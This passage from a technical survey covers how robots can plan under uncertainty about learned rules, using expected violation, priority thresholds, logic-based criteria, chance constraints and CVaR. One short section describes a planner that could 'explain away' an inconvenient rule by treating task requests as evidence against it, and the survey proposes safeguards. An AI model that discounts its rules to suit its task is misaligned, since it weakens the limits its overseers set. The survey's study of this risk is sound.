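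Soft-constraint learning removes this requirement by estimating a penalty for each rule instead of a ban. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) starts with a known reward and subtracts penalties from it. The learner predicts how often demonstrators would visit each kind of state or use each action under the current penalties. It raises the penalty on anything they do less often than predicted and lowers it on anything they do more often. One emergency trip then slightly lowers the penalty on the waiting room but leaves the rule in place.

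The penalties are in the same units as the reward, so a planner can use them directly as weights. Glazier and colleagues also convert each penalty $c$ into a probability that the constraint exists:

$$\zeta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c-\sigma)/\sigma}}$$

where $\sigma$ is a pooled standard deviation of the original and learned rewards. This is a rescaled penalty rather than a posterior computed from a prior. A penalty of exactly zero always gives a probability of 0.27, however many demonstrations support it.

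Glazier and colleagues compared the method with Scobee and Sastry's on the grid that Scobee and Sastry had used, treating $\zeta \ge 0.6$ as a constraint. The method did better when there were few demonstrations and about as well when there were more. They then tested it on random grids with six constrained states, a 10% chance that an action would fail, and ten sets of 100 simulated demonstrations. At the best threshold, it almost never added a constraint that didn't exist.

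Those tests provide less evidence about how well the method learns the importance of a rule. Every violation had the same penalty of 50, while an ordinary step had a penalty of 4. A demonstrator would accept a detour of up to 12 steps to avoid one violation, so most violations were probably accidents caused by failed actions. The demonstrators were also simulated agents rather than people.

Simpler methods seem more likely to infer false constraints. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, discuss one that adjusts rewards by counting how often demonstrators take each action in each state. They expect it to find many false constraints because it does not look for a minimal set.

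A related method learns the weights of rules that the designer has already listed. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, look for the weights under which their norm-suspending planner would behave most like the demonstrator. They tested the method on a 3-by-3 grid where moves succeed 80% of the time. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell and has two norms, to always be in the top-left "good" cell and to never be in the "bad" cell between the start and the good cell. The learner also had to consider two distracting norms, to avoid the good cell and to stay in the bad one.

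Each demonstrator produced ten episodes of ten steps. The weights in the table add up to 1, apart from rounding.

| Actual weights (seek good, avoid bad) | Demonstrator's behaviour | Recovered weights (seek good, avoid bad, avoid good, seek bad) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | goes straight through the bad cell | 0.668, 0.332, 0, 0 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | goes through the centre | 0.324, 0.673, 0.002, 0 |
| 0.08, 0.92 | goes round the far side | 0.082, 0.898, 0, 0.019 |
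| 0.06, 0.94 | ignores the good cell | 0, 0.934, 0.066, 0 |

In the first three cases, the recovered weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy in every cell, but they differed from the actual weights, which the demonstrations could not have determined. The agent takes the central route whenever avoiding the bad cell weighs between about 1.82 and 9.5 times as much as seeking the good one. In the second case, the actual ratio was 3 and the recovered ratio was about 2.1. On another map where the choice changed at a ratio of 2.5, the learner and the demonstrator would break different norms.

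The result was worse in the fourth case, where the learner gave no weight to a real norm and some weight to its opposite, and its policy was wrong in some cells. On a map with no bad cell, the learner would avoid the good cell that the demonstrator would go to. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect the cause is a parameter that controls how closely the model approximates optimal behaviour. They also say the method is impractical for real systems because its running time is exponential in the number of norms.

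### Infeasibility as evidence

A conflict may itself be a reason to doubt the learned rules. Suppose a nurse asks the robot to take a package to the ward, and the learned rules make that impossible. The argument goes like this:

1. The nurse knows the real rules and the state of the building, and seldom assigns a task that cannot be done lawfully.
2. If the conflicting rules are all real, the nurse was therefore unlikely to assign this task. If at least one is imaginary, the task may be perfectly ordinary.
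3. The nurse did assign it.
4. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that all the conflicting rules are real goes down.

Let $p$ be the probability, before the request, that both rules in a conflicting pair are real. Let $r$ be how often the nurse assigns impossible tasks relative to possible ones. Then

$$P(\text{both real} \mid \text{request}) = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + 1 - p}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $r = 0.1$, the probability falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. If the nurse assigns possible and impossible tasks equally often, $r$ is 1 and the probability stays at 0.5.

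The less probable rule loses more probability. For example, if the rules are independent and have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, then $r = 0.1$ lowers the first to about 0.81 and the second to about 0.22.

McPherson and colleagues build a limited version of this idea into the inference. Their learner never makes a risk limit so strict that it would, by itself, rule out every action in some state. But it checks each limit separately. If one limit rules out turning left and another rules out turning right, both can pass and together leave the robot with no permitted action.

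The first premise is the weakest. The nurse may not know that a cleaner has just washed the corridor, and in that case the request is not evidence about the rules. Real rules also often conflict. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz describe conflicts between norms as more usual than exceptional in everyday life. Some people may even give a robot jobs they are not allowed to do themselves. If that makes impossible tasks twice as common as possible ones, $r$ is 2 and the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The planner may also have missed a compliant plan, in which case the task is possible.

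### Explaining away inconvenient rules

One objection is that a planner could use this argument to dismiss any rule that conflicts with its task. A rule against entering the waiting room matters only when somebody has a reason to enter, and the argument would weaken the rule in exactly those cases.

Strong evidence for the rules limits the effect of a single request. If $p$ is 0.99, one request with $r = 0.1$ lowers it only to about 0.91. But if every request counts as new evidence, three such requests lower it to about 0.09, even if the same nurse made the same mistake three times. Repeated requests with a common cause should therefore count as little more than one.

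A planner that chooses $r$ freely can reach whatever conclusion suits the task. It is safer to estimate $r$ from a record of how often people assigned impossible tasks when the rules were known for certain. The update should also apply only to tasks that people assign. If the nurse asked for a delivery and the planner itself set the two-minute target, the conflict with that target is no evidence about the hospital's rules.

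## Minimising expected violation under uncertain constraints

A robot usually has to act before it knows which of its learned rules are correct. One approach scores each plan by its expected violation, which is its violation averaged over the posterior distribution on rules.

### Weighting each rule by its probability

Let $z_i$ be 1 if rule $i$ is real and 0 if it isn't. A planner that knew every $z_i$ would give plan $p$ a total violation of $\sum_i z_i w_i v_i(p)$, because breaking an imaginary rule does no harm. Averaging over the posterior gives

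$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i z_i\, w_i\, v_i(p)\right] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[z_i]\, w_i\, v_i(p) = \sum_i q_i\, w_i\, v_i(p)$$

where $q_i$ is the posterior probability that rule $i$ is real. The average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages, so this works whether or not the rules are independent.

Here are the three hospital plans with all weights at 1 and two different sets of probabilities for distance, marked area and speed limit:

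| Plan | Violations | Expected total, probabilities (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | Expected total, probabilities (0.9, 0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 7) | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| B | (3, 3, 3) | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| C | (0, 4, 2) | 3.8 | 2.2 |

If the speed limit probably doesn't exist, the robot waits for the people to pass and then drives fast (plan A). If the floor marking is probably left over from building work, the robot goes through the marked area (plan C). Plan A beats plan C whenever the speed limit is less than 0.8 times as probable as the marked-area rule. Plan B can be the best choice only if the rule on distance from people is less than a twelfth as probable as the speed limit. The same fraction applied to the weights when the rules were certain, because the formula depends only on $q_i w_i$.

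A planner that can already minimise a weighted total can therefore replace each weight $w_i$ with $q_i w_i$ and run the same search. Wongpiromsarn similarly says that existing planning algorithms for rulebooks still work in uncertain surroundings if the planner uses expected violations and each violation adds up along the trajectory.

Correlations between rules do not affect the expected total violation. Suppose a route crosses two floor markings, each real with probability 0.5, and each adds 4 to the total violation if it is real. If the same contractor painted both on the same day, perhaps they are either both real or both obsolete, so the total is 8 or 0. If one marking replaced the other, exactly one is real and the total is always 4. The expected total is 4 in both cases. The learner needs only one probability per rule, instead of one for every possible set of rules. But a hospital that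 prefers a certain violation of 4 to an even chance of 0 or 8 cannot express that preference through an expected total.

Correlations do matter if the planner minimises the expected value of the largest violation. This expected value is 2 if the markings are either both real or both obsolete, and 4 if exactly one is real. Correlations also matter if the robot can learn about the rules on the way, because fresh paint on one marking may be evidence about the other.

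### A doubtful grave rule and a certain minor one

A rule with probability 0.01 and weight 100 has the same effect on the expected total as a rule with probability 1 and weight 1. Whether the two should count equally depends partly on whether high severity should ever make up for low probability.

A case by the philosopher Frank Jackson, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, suggests that a robot may reasonably break a minor rule for certain to avoid a small chance of breaking a grave one. A doctor can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but the doctor can't tell which. The doctor should obviously prescribe drug A, even though it is almost certainly not the best drug. A planner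 that maximised only its chance of making the ideal choice would pick B or C.

Averages over many decisions also support the formula when the doubts are unrelated. If a robot breaks 100 unrelated grave rules of this kind, about one of them will turn out to be real, and the expected total is 100, the same as for breaking 100 certain minor rules. But a robot that crosses the same doubtful floor marking 100 times has a 99% chance of having done nothing wrong and a 1% chance of having broken a grave rule every time, for a total of 10,000. The expected total is still 100, but repetition does not bring the actual total closer to it.

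The main objection is that improbable rules with enormous weights can determine the decision. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. The room on the right contains one collapsed person, and the room on the left has a 50% chance of containing four people. The robot has 99% confidence in a theory that requires saving the most lives on average, and 1% confidence in a theory that imposes an absolute duty to rescue anyone in evident danger.

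| Room | Score under the 99% theory | Score under the 1% theory | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Higher scores are better, so the robot goes right, even though this is the wrong choice under the theory in which it has 99% confidence. Szabo and colleagues call this fanaticism. They prove that expected scores are always vulnerable to it, because one can add theories with arbitrarily small total probability that then determine the ranking.

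Szabo and colleagues propose two less sensitive ways to combine the scores. A trimmed mean discards the most extreme scores for each action, up to a chosen share of the probability at each end. The weighted median takes the middle score. Both methods send the firefighting robot to the room on the left, but they also discard warnings worth acting on. If a plan breaks only one possible rule and that rule has a probability of 0.4, the plan's median violation is zero, even if the rule protects people from serious injury. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that the median ignores every other theory once one has a probability above 0.5, and they suggest moderate trimming as a compromise.

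The objection seems weaker for safety rules than for moral theories. There was no agreed scale for comparing the two theories' scores, but a hospital can at least ask how many minor breaches it would accept to prevent one injury. If it considers an injury 100 times as bad as a scuffed floor, then it should give a 1% chance of injury as much weight as a certain scuff. Similarly, it is reasonable rather than fanatical for a driver to avoid a cardboard box because it might contain a child.

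Perhaps neither number deserves that much trust. In the porter example, switching to the lower prior would cut the courtyard ban's contribution to the expected total by more than two thirds. Small probabilities are even harder to estimate, because demonstrations rarely distinguish a rule with probability 0.01 from one with probability 0.001, even though the first adds ten times as much to the expected total for the same violation. Many doubtful rules can also outweigh a certain one. If a shortcut breaks 500 possible rules by 1 each, and each rule has a probability of 0.02, the expected total is 10, which is more than the 9 from breaking a rule that certainly applies by 9.

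Some learners output probabilities that already depend on importance. The formula that Glazier and colleagues use to turn penalties into probabilities gives 0.5 for a penalty equal to the scaling constant $\sigma$ and 0.88 for a penalty three times as large. The planner should use the penalties alone, because multiplying each penalty by its probability would make the larger one count 5.3 times as much, although it is only three times as large.

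Even when the product is right, the system should store the weight and the probability separately, because the product alone doesn't distinguish the doubtful grave rule from the certain minor one. If a nurse confirms that the grave rule is real, its effective weight should rise from 1 to 100, whereas confirming the minor rule changes nothing.

### Planning with the average rule

Averaging the violations is different from averaging the rules and planning as if the average were the true rule. Suppose a speed limit is equally likely to be 8 or 12 km/h. A robot driving at 10 km/h does not exceed the average limit, which is 10. But its expected violation is 1 km/h, because there is an even chance that the real limit is 8 and the robot is exceeding it by 2.

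| Speed (km/h) | Violation of the average limit | Expected violation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 13 | 3 | 3 |

The average limit never overstates the expected violation, and it understates it at every speed between the two possible limits. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the violation $\max(0, x - b)$ is a convex function of the limit $b$:

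$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ x-b)\right] \ \ge\ \max\left(0,\ x - \mathbb{E}[b]\right)$$

The error also changes which speed the planner chooses. Suppose each extra km/h is worth a constant $g$ units of violation to the hospital. A planner that minimises expected violation minus this benefit drives at 8 km/h if $g$ is below 0.5 and at 12 km/h if $g$ is between 0.5 and 1. A planner that uses the average limit drives at 10 km/h in both cases, which is never the unique best speed under the first planner's objective.

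When the uncertain quantity is a position instead of a speed, planning with the average can make a violation more likely. For example, a corridor three metres wide might have a forbidden strip one metre wide along either the left wall or the right wall, with both equally likely. The average position of the strip is the middle of the corridor. A robot that avoids this average position will drive along one of the walls and have a 50% chance of breaking the rule, although the middle is the only part that is certainly allowed.

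Planning with an average can also make a robot too cautious. Subramanian and colleagues explain that learners often score a trajectory's feasibility by multiplying the scores of its steps, though their own method does not require this. Suppose an area takes five steps to cross and is off limits with probability 0.5. If the learner averages over the two possibilities before multiplying, each step gets a feasibility of 0.5 and the whole crossing gets about 0.03. But the crossing is allowed with probability 0.5, because a single unknown rule covers all five steps. The correlation between steps matters here because the learner multiplies the scores instead of adding them.

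Replacing an uncertain quantity with its average does not change the expected violation if the violation is linear in that quantity. The violation is linear in whether a rule exists and in the rule's weight, so the planner can use $q_i w_i$ in the formula for the expected total. It is generally not linear in a rule's boundary, so the planner should calculate the violation under each possible boundary and then average the results. Subramanian and colleagues also point out that a mean constraint may be laxer than the true one. In the speed example, the average limit is laxer than the true limit half the time.

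### Strict priority under doubt

Ranking the rules prevents minor violations from outweighing grave ones, but it leads to poor choices when a high-ranking rule is improbable. Suppose the top rule exists with probability 0.01 and a lower rule with probability 0.95. One plan breaks only the top rule, by 1, and another breaks only the lower rule, by 1. The first plan has an expected violation of 0.01 on the top rule, and the second has 0. A planner that compares expected violations in strict order of rank must therefore choose the second plan, even though the lower rule is far more likely to exist. It would make the same choice if the top rule's probability were one in a billion.

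In the hospital example, the constraints in order of priority are distance, marked area and speed limit, with probabilities 0.9, 0.01 and 0.95. Plans A and C both have an expected distance violation of zero. On the marked area, plan A's expected violation is 0 and plan C's is 0.04, so the robot follows plan A, even though plan A's expected speeding violation is 6.65, compared with 1.9 for plan C.

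Lower-ranked rules often lose their influence when the rules are learned, because a learner seldom assigns a possible rule a probability of exactly zero. Plans that would have tied on the top rules then differ by tiny amounts, and those differences decide the choice before the lower-ranked rules are considered.

Implementing strict priority with an infinite weight is worse. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* gives the example of three medicines that all cure a fatal disease but may cause a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If death has infinite disutility, all three have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the calculation gives the doctor no reason to choose the safest. Comparing expected violations rule by rule at least ranks the medicines correctly.

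Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three policies for an action that might break a top-priority rule:

- Forbidding the action at any probability above zero is absurdly demanding, because almost any action has some chance of breaking almost any rule.
- Forbidding it only when the probability is 1 makes the rule pointless, because almost nothing is certain.
- Forbidding it above some threshold probability can permit each of two actions while forbidding the pair.

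The threshold is the most practical of these. Wongpiromsarn builds one into rulebooks, with a separate threshold $\gamma_i$ for each rule. If the planner measures risk by expected violation, it replaces the violation of rule $i$ with

$$r_i(p) = \max\left(0,\ \mathbb{E}[z_i v_i(p)] - \gamma_i\right)$$

Wongpiromsarn applies the idea to uncertainty about other road users, but it works the same way for uncertainty about whether a rule exists. With a threshold of 0.05 for the marked area, plan C's 0.04 counts as zero, so plans A and C tie, and C ranks higher because it does better on the speed limit.

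The threshold can change the plan. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car approaches pedestrians on the pavement at 15 m/s, and the violation of the collision rule is the square of the impact speed. If the car keeps its speed, there is a 0.001 chance that someone steps out, so the expected violation is 0.225. Slowing gently raises the expected violation to 1.75, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. Braking hard and swerving a metre both avoid a collision, but braking hard disrupts traffic and passengers, and swerving breaks the higher-ranked lane rule. The car brakes hard when all thresholds are zero, but keeps its speed when the collision threshold is raised to 0.3.

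Huemer's objection to thresholds, that individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one, matters for robots that replan. Suppose the threshold for entering a restricted area is a probability of 0.05, and a route crosses two marked areas that are independently real with probability 0.04 each. Crossing either area alone is acceptable, but the probability that at least one is real is 0.078. A planner that checks the whole route rejects it, but one that checks each leg separately crosses both areas. Huemer's own example is the criminal trial, where any standard of proof short of certainty means a court system will eventually punish innocent people.

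In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) suggests rounding the expected violation of a duty to the nearest multiple of some unit. If the unit is 0.1, plan C's 0.04 rounds to zero and the robot again chooses plan C. Rounding works better than ignoring small probabilities because it takes severity into account. A 0.001 chance of killing one person may round to zero, but the same chance of killing a billion people doesn't. Barrington breaks ties by overall expected value, which includes the harm that rounding removed, so the planner does not take needless risks below the cut-off. To deal with a risk split into many small parts, he proposes finer rounding once an agent has taken some of the risk. The robot would then have to record the doubtful areas it has crossed. Cut-offs between rounded values still cause near-ties, as they do in the levels used by Halder and colleagues.

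Smith proposes a different test for which risks a planner may ignore, based on how abnormal an outcome would be as well as how probable it is. This test may suit accidents, which can be compared with a normal course of events, but it is less clear what would make it abnormal for a floor marking to be real.

Changing the probabilities to suit the situation is a riskier fix. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that a class of such adjustments violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires a decision-maker to prefer one action to another if every theory under consideration ranks it higher. A planner can violate this principle by using different probabilities for different plans. Suppose plan F has violations of 2 and 10 under two possible rule sets, and plan G has 1 and 9. Plan G is better under both. But if the planner gives the first rule set a probability of 0.9 when it scores plan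 F and 0.5 when it scores plan G, the expected violation is 2.8 for F and 5 for G, so it chooses plan F.

A designer may want some rules to keep strict priority even under doubt. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives a shutdown instruction priority over a robot's other tasks. If stopping is safe and causes little disruption, stopping for a signal that is probably spurious does little harm. According to the paper, strict priorities become much harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes uncertain, but they are workable if the surrounding system can handle the move to a safe state.

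### Planning with a belief over formulas

Expected violation has a close counterpart in temporal logic. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, give the planner a probability distribution over LTL formulas, each a complete description of what the task might require. A plan scores +1 on a formula if it satisfies it and −1 otherwise. They define four criteria for combining the scores:

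- "Most likely" satisfies the formula with the highest probability and ignores the rest.
- "Maximum coverage" satisfies as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- "Minimum regret" maximises the sum of the scores, each multiplied by the formula's probability.
- "Chance constrained" keeps the most probable formulas until their combined probability reaches $1 - \delta$, drops the others, and maximises the probability-weighted score on those it kept.

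The "minimum regret" criterion maximises expected satisfaction. If a plan has probability $P$ of violating the true formula, its score is $1 - 2P$, so maximising the score minimises $P$. This is the same as minimising expected violation with a yes-or-no measure and equal weights. It differs from minimax regret, which compares a plan with the best available plan under each hypothesis and minimises the largest shortfall.

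An example with an agent that can visit several locations illustrates the difference between the criteria. Two formulas, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, each require a visit to a different location and forbid a third location, $W_2$. Another formula, with probability 0.8, requires a visit to $W_2$, so no plan can satisfy all three.

| Plan | Formulas satisfied | Probability of satisfying the true formula | Expected score |
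|---|---|---|---|
| Visit both other locations, avoid $W_2$ | 2 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Visit $W_2$ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Under maximum coverage, the agent avoids $W_2$, a choice that is wrong with probability 0.8. Under minimum regret and the most likely criterion, it visits $W_2$. Minimax regret would not distinguish the two plans, since each fails completely under some formula that another plan would satisfy. If the agent could choose at random, it would minimise its maximum regret by tossing a fair coin, despite the four-to-one odds in favour of $W_2$.

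Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts, because the robot should satisfy as many of their views as possible. They consider minimum regret the natural choice for formulas inferred from demonstrations. Counting formulas seems particularly unsuitable there, because a learner can list many slight variants of the same guess. The most likely criterion is also sensitive to such variants. If the 0.8 were spread over eight variants that all require a visit to $W_2$, each would have a probability of 0.1, and the most likely formula would be the one with 0.15.

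None of the four criteria takes severity into account. If visiting $W_2$ when it is forbidden were five times as bad as missing a required visit, going there would have an expected violation of $0.2 \times 5 = 1$, against 0.8 for staying away. Avoiding $W_2$ would then be the best choice, even though visiting it is probably required.

Caution requires less sacrifice when the formulas are compatible. In another example, three formulas with probabilities 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35 each require a visit to a different location. The most-likely criterion guarantees only one of the visits. The minimum-regret and maximum-coverage criteria guarantee all three, while the chance-constrained criterion with $\delta = 0.3$ drops the formula with probability 0.25 and guarantees the other two.

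To plan with several formulas, Shah and colleagues build an automaton that tracks what remains under each one. In the worst case, its size grows exponentially with the number of formulas, but formulas learned from the same demonstrations overlap a good deal. They then combine the automaton with a model of the environment and train a policy by reinforcement learning. The robot can use each action it tries to update its estimates for every automaton state, because the physical result doesn't depend on which formula is true. In their tests, this made learning faster and less variable.

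### Setting the table

They tested the approach on a robot arm that sets a dinner table with eight pieces. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl form a stack, so the robot must place them in order, which leaves 6,720 valid sequences. The robot started from a distribution over 25 formulas, inferred from 30 human demonstrations, and the true formula was only the fourth most likely. For each criterion tested, they ran the trained policy 20 times on the real robot and 20,000 times in simulation, where each placement had an 80% chance of success.

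| Criterion | Formulas used | Automaton states | Violations in 20 robot runs | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, $\delta = 0.1$ | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, $\delta = 0.3$ | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

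The most likely formula lacked one of the real ordering constraints, and a robot following it broke that constraint in about half the simulated runs, roughly as expected if it placed two of the pieces in random order. Minimising regret avoided nearly all of these violations, even though the true formula was unknown.

More surprisingly, the chance-constrained planner with $\delta = 0.3$ broke the real constraints in only 13 runs, even though it kept only the three most likely formulas and so dropped the true one. The formulas it kept evidently covered most of what the true formula required. With $\delta = 0.1$, it kept four formulas, including the true one, and used less than a sixth of the automaton states that minimum regret did. It performed about as well as minimum regret, since the difference between 3 and 5 violations is too small to matter.

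Shah and colleagues describe a trade-off between computation, the risk of violations and what they call creativity, the number of different orders the robot uses. On a dinner table, following an imaginary ordering rule mostly just reduces variety a little. In the hospital, it can mean breaking a real rule, and the table experiment provides little evidence of how well the method handles that.

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), a follow-up by the same group, uses the same four criteria to plan with a belief over formulas when people train a robot interactively. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (Taheri and Aksaray, 2025) instead assumes that the robot knows its task, such as visiting region 1 and then region 2, but has only probabilities for where the regions are. The planner builds these probabilities into the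 product automaton and replans as the robot moves.

*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) deals with faulty or incomplete recordings of demonstrations. Its method generates possible corrected versions of each recording and looks for a minimal formula consistent with at least one version of each. In the paper's tests, the method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than existing methods did. But it doesn't assign the formula a probability, so a planner would still need a separate estimate of how likely the formula is to be right.

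## Worst-case and chance-constrained planning over possible constraints

Expected violation can be low even when there is a small chance of a very bad outcome, and it is only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute it. A cautious designer may instead plan for the least favourable rule set that could apply, or limit the probability that the robot breaks any rule that actually applies.

### The worst case over hypotheses

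Call each possible rule set a hypothesis, $h$, and let $V(p,h)$ be the violation of plan $p$ if $h$ is true. A worst-case planner solves

$$\min_p \ \max_{h \,:\, P(h) > 0} \ V(p,h)$$

Worst-case planning takes the maximum over hypotheses, only one of which is true, whereas minimising the largest violation takes it over rules that all apply at the same time. The designer still has to decide whether $V$ is the total violation or the largest one.

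Suppose any subset of the three hospital rules could be the true rule set. Adding a rule never lowers a plan's violation, so every plan's worst case is that all three rules are real. A worst-case planner therefore chooses as if all three rules were certain, whatever their probabilities. It chooses plan C when minimizing total violation and plan B when minimizing maximum violation.

A very unlikely rule can therefore determine which plan the planner chooses. Suppose the distance and marked-area rules each have a probability of 0.9 and the speed limit has a probability of one in a million. Plan A almost certainly breaks no real rule, while plan C breaks one with probability 0.9. A worst-case planner that minimizes total violation still chooses plan C, because its worst case is 6 and plan A's is 7. If the learner had ruled out the speed limit, plan A's worst case would be zero and the planner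 would choose it. The choice depends on whether the speed limit's probability is zero or one in a million, and no realistic number of demonstrations could settle that.

Hard constraints cause more trouble, because the planner may find no plan. Picallo and Dörfler (2019), in *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization*, point out that improbable extremes can shrink the set of acceptable solutions or empty it. In their example, the length of a vector must not exceed a normally distributed random radius with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A length of 1.35 is acceptable with probability 0.95, but no length is acceptable in the worst case, because a normal distribution has no lowest value. Sampling doesn't remove the problem, since the smallest of 923 sampled radii averages −0.21 and a vector can't have negative length. Discarding the five smallest samples raises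 the average limit to 0.49.

Planning for the worst case makes more sense when every hypothesis is a serious possibility and there is no basis for assigning probabilities. It is also harmless when some plan satisfies all the possible rules with little loss in performance.

### Limiting the chance of breaking a real rule

A chance constraint requires a plan to be safe with at least a stated probability. Here, "safe" means that the plan breaks no real rule:

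$$\min_p \ J(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\left(p \text{ breaks no real rule}\right) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the planner picks the plan with the lowest task cost among those that are safe with probability at least 0.95. If no plan meets that threshold, it can find the smallest achievable $\varepsilon$, which gives the plan with the lowest risk.

Here are the hospital plans if the rules on distance, the marked area and speed are independently real with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9:

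| Plan | Rules it would break | Chance of breaking no real rule | Expected total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | speed | 0.10 | 6.3 |
| B | all three | 0.009 | 5.7 |
| C | marked area, speed | 0.09 | 2.2 |

Plan A's risk is the smallest, but only one percentage point below plan C's, and A's expected violation is nearly three times as large as C's. A's risk would be no higher than C's under any probabilities, because C breaks every rule that A breaks and one more. Like counting broken rules, the smallest-risk criterion is flawed because it ignores how badly a plan breaks them.

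The designer can account for severity by limiting the probability of a large violation instead. The probability that the total stays at 3 or below is 0.9 for plan C, 0.17 for plan B and 0.1 for plan A. This criterion clearly favors plan C, but it requires someone to choose the threshold of 3.

Engineers more often use chance constraints when the rules are known and the robot is unsure of its own position. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (Han, Verhagen and colleagues, 2026) builds such constraints into STL formulas. If the position error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm, a robot that must stay on one side of a boundary with probability 0.95 needs an extra 16 cm of clearance in its plan. It may also detour to a place where its sensors locate it more precisely.

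The same calculation works for a rule whose boundary is uncertain. If the required distance from people is normally distributed with a mean of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 10 cm, the robot should keep 1.16 metres away. But extra margin doesn't help when every available plan would break a rule that might not exist.

### When doubtful rules stand or fall together

Correlations between rules affect a plan's chance of compliance but not its expected total violation. Suppose the marked-area rule and the speed limit are each real with probability 0.5. Plan C breaks both, so it complies only if neither is real. The probability of that is 0.25 if the rules are independent. It is 0.5 if either both are real or neither is, perhaps because they come from the same old safety notice. If exactly one is sure to be real, the probability is zero. Plan C's expected violation is 3 in all three cases.

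Plan A breaks only the speed limit, so its chance of breaking a rule that applies is 0.5 whether or not the rules are independent. If the hospital accepts $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and the rules are independent, plan A qualifies and plan C doesn't. If the rules either all apply or all don't, both plans qualify and the planner chooses the one with the lower task cost.

The effect grows with the number of doubtful rules. A route that crosses ten markings, each real with probability 0.1, has a 35% chance of breaking no real rule if the markings are independent, but a 90% chance if they are either all real or all obsolete. A designer who has only a probability for each rule can use the sum of those probabilities as an upper bound on the chance of breaking at least one real rule. Here the sum is 1, so the bound gives no guarantee.

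A learner that supports chance constraints therefore has to keep probabilities for whole rule sets. A long list of rules has too many subsets to track, so planners usually use a sample of hypotheses instead.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average violation over the worst outcomes, which together have probability $\alpha$. It equals the expected violation when $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the worst-case violation as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

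The next table assumes the rules are independent and uses the other set of probabilities from the earlier comparison of expected violations: 0.9 for distance, 0.9 for the marked area and 0.1 for the speed limit.

| Plan | Expected total | Average of worst 20% | Average of worst 5% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 3.5 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 5.7 | 7.2 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 3.8 | 4.9 | 6 | 6 |

Plan A breaks a real rule with probability 0.1, so the worst 20% of its outcomes are half violations of 7 and half zeros, which average 3.5. Plan A has the lowest CVaR if $\alpha$ is above 0.13, and plan C has the lowest if $\alpha$ is below 0.13.

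Unlike an expected total, CVaR can express a preference for a certain violation of 4 over an even chance of 0 or 8. Both have an expected violation of 4, but the worst half of outcomes averages 4 for the first and 8 for the second. Very improbable rules also have little effect on CVaR. If the speed limit has a probability of one in a million, it raises plan A's CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ by only 0.00014, and plan A has the lower CVaR.

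The planner can compute CVaR without sorting the outcomes, by minimising over an extra variable $t$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(p) = \min_t \left[\, t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ V(p,h) - t\right)\right] \right]$$

With $N$ sampled hypotheses, this becomes a linear penalty with one slack variable per sample, each weighted by $1/(\alpha N)$. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to choose a pension fund's investments. It minimises the average loss over the worst 5% of 1,255 market scenarios, so the weight is about 0.016.

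The designer still has to choose $\alpha$, and the violations need a common scale, as they do for an expected total. Like a chance constraint, CVaR depends on how the rules are correlated.

### Keeping every constraint that fits the demonstrations

In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) apply the smallest-risk idea to constraints learned from demonstrations. Their earlier work planned only trajectories that satisfied every constraint consistent with the data. They point out that a demonstration in a cluttered home touches few of the obstacles, so the region that is certainly safe can be tiny or disconnected.

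They assume that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning no small change would have improved it without breaking a constraint. They describe the forbidden region as a union of boxes and look for all the edge positions that would make the demonstrations locally optimal. A demonstration that bends round an obstacle shows where the near edge is but gives little information about the far side.

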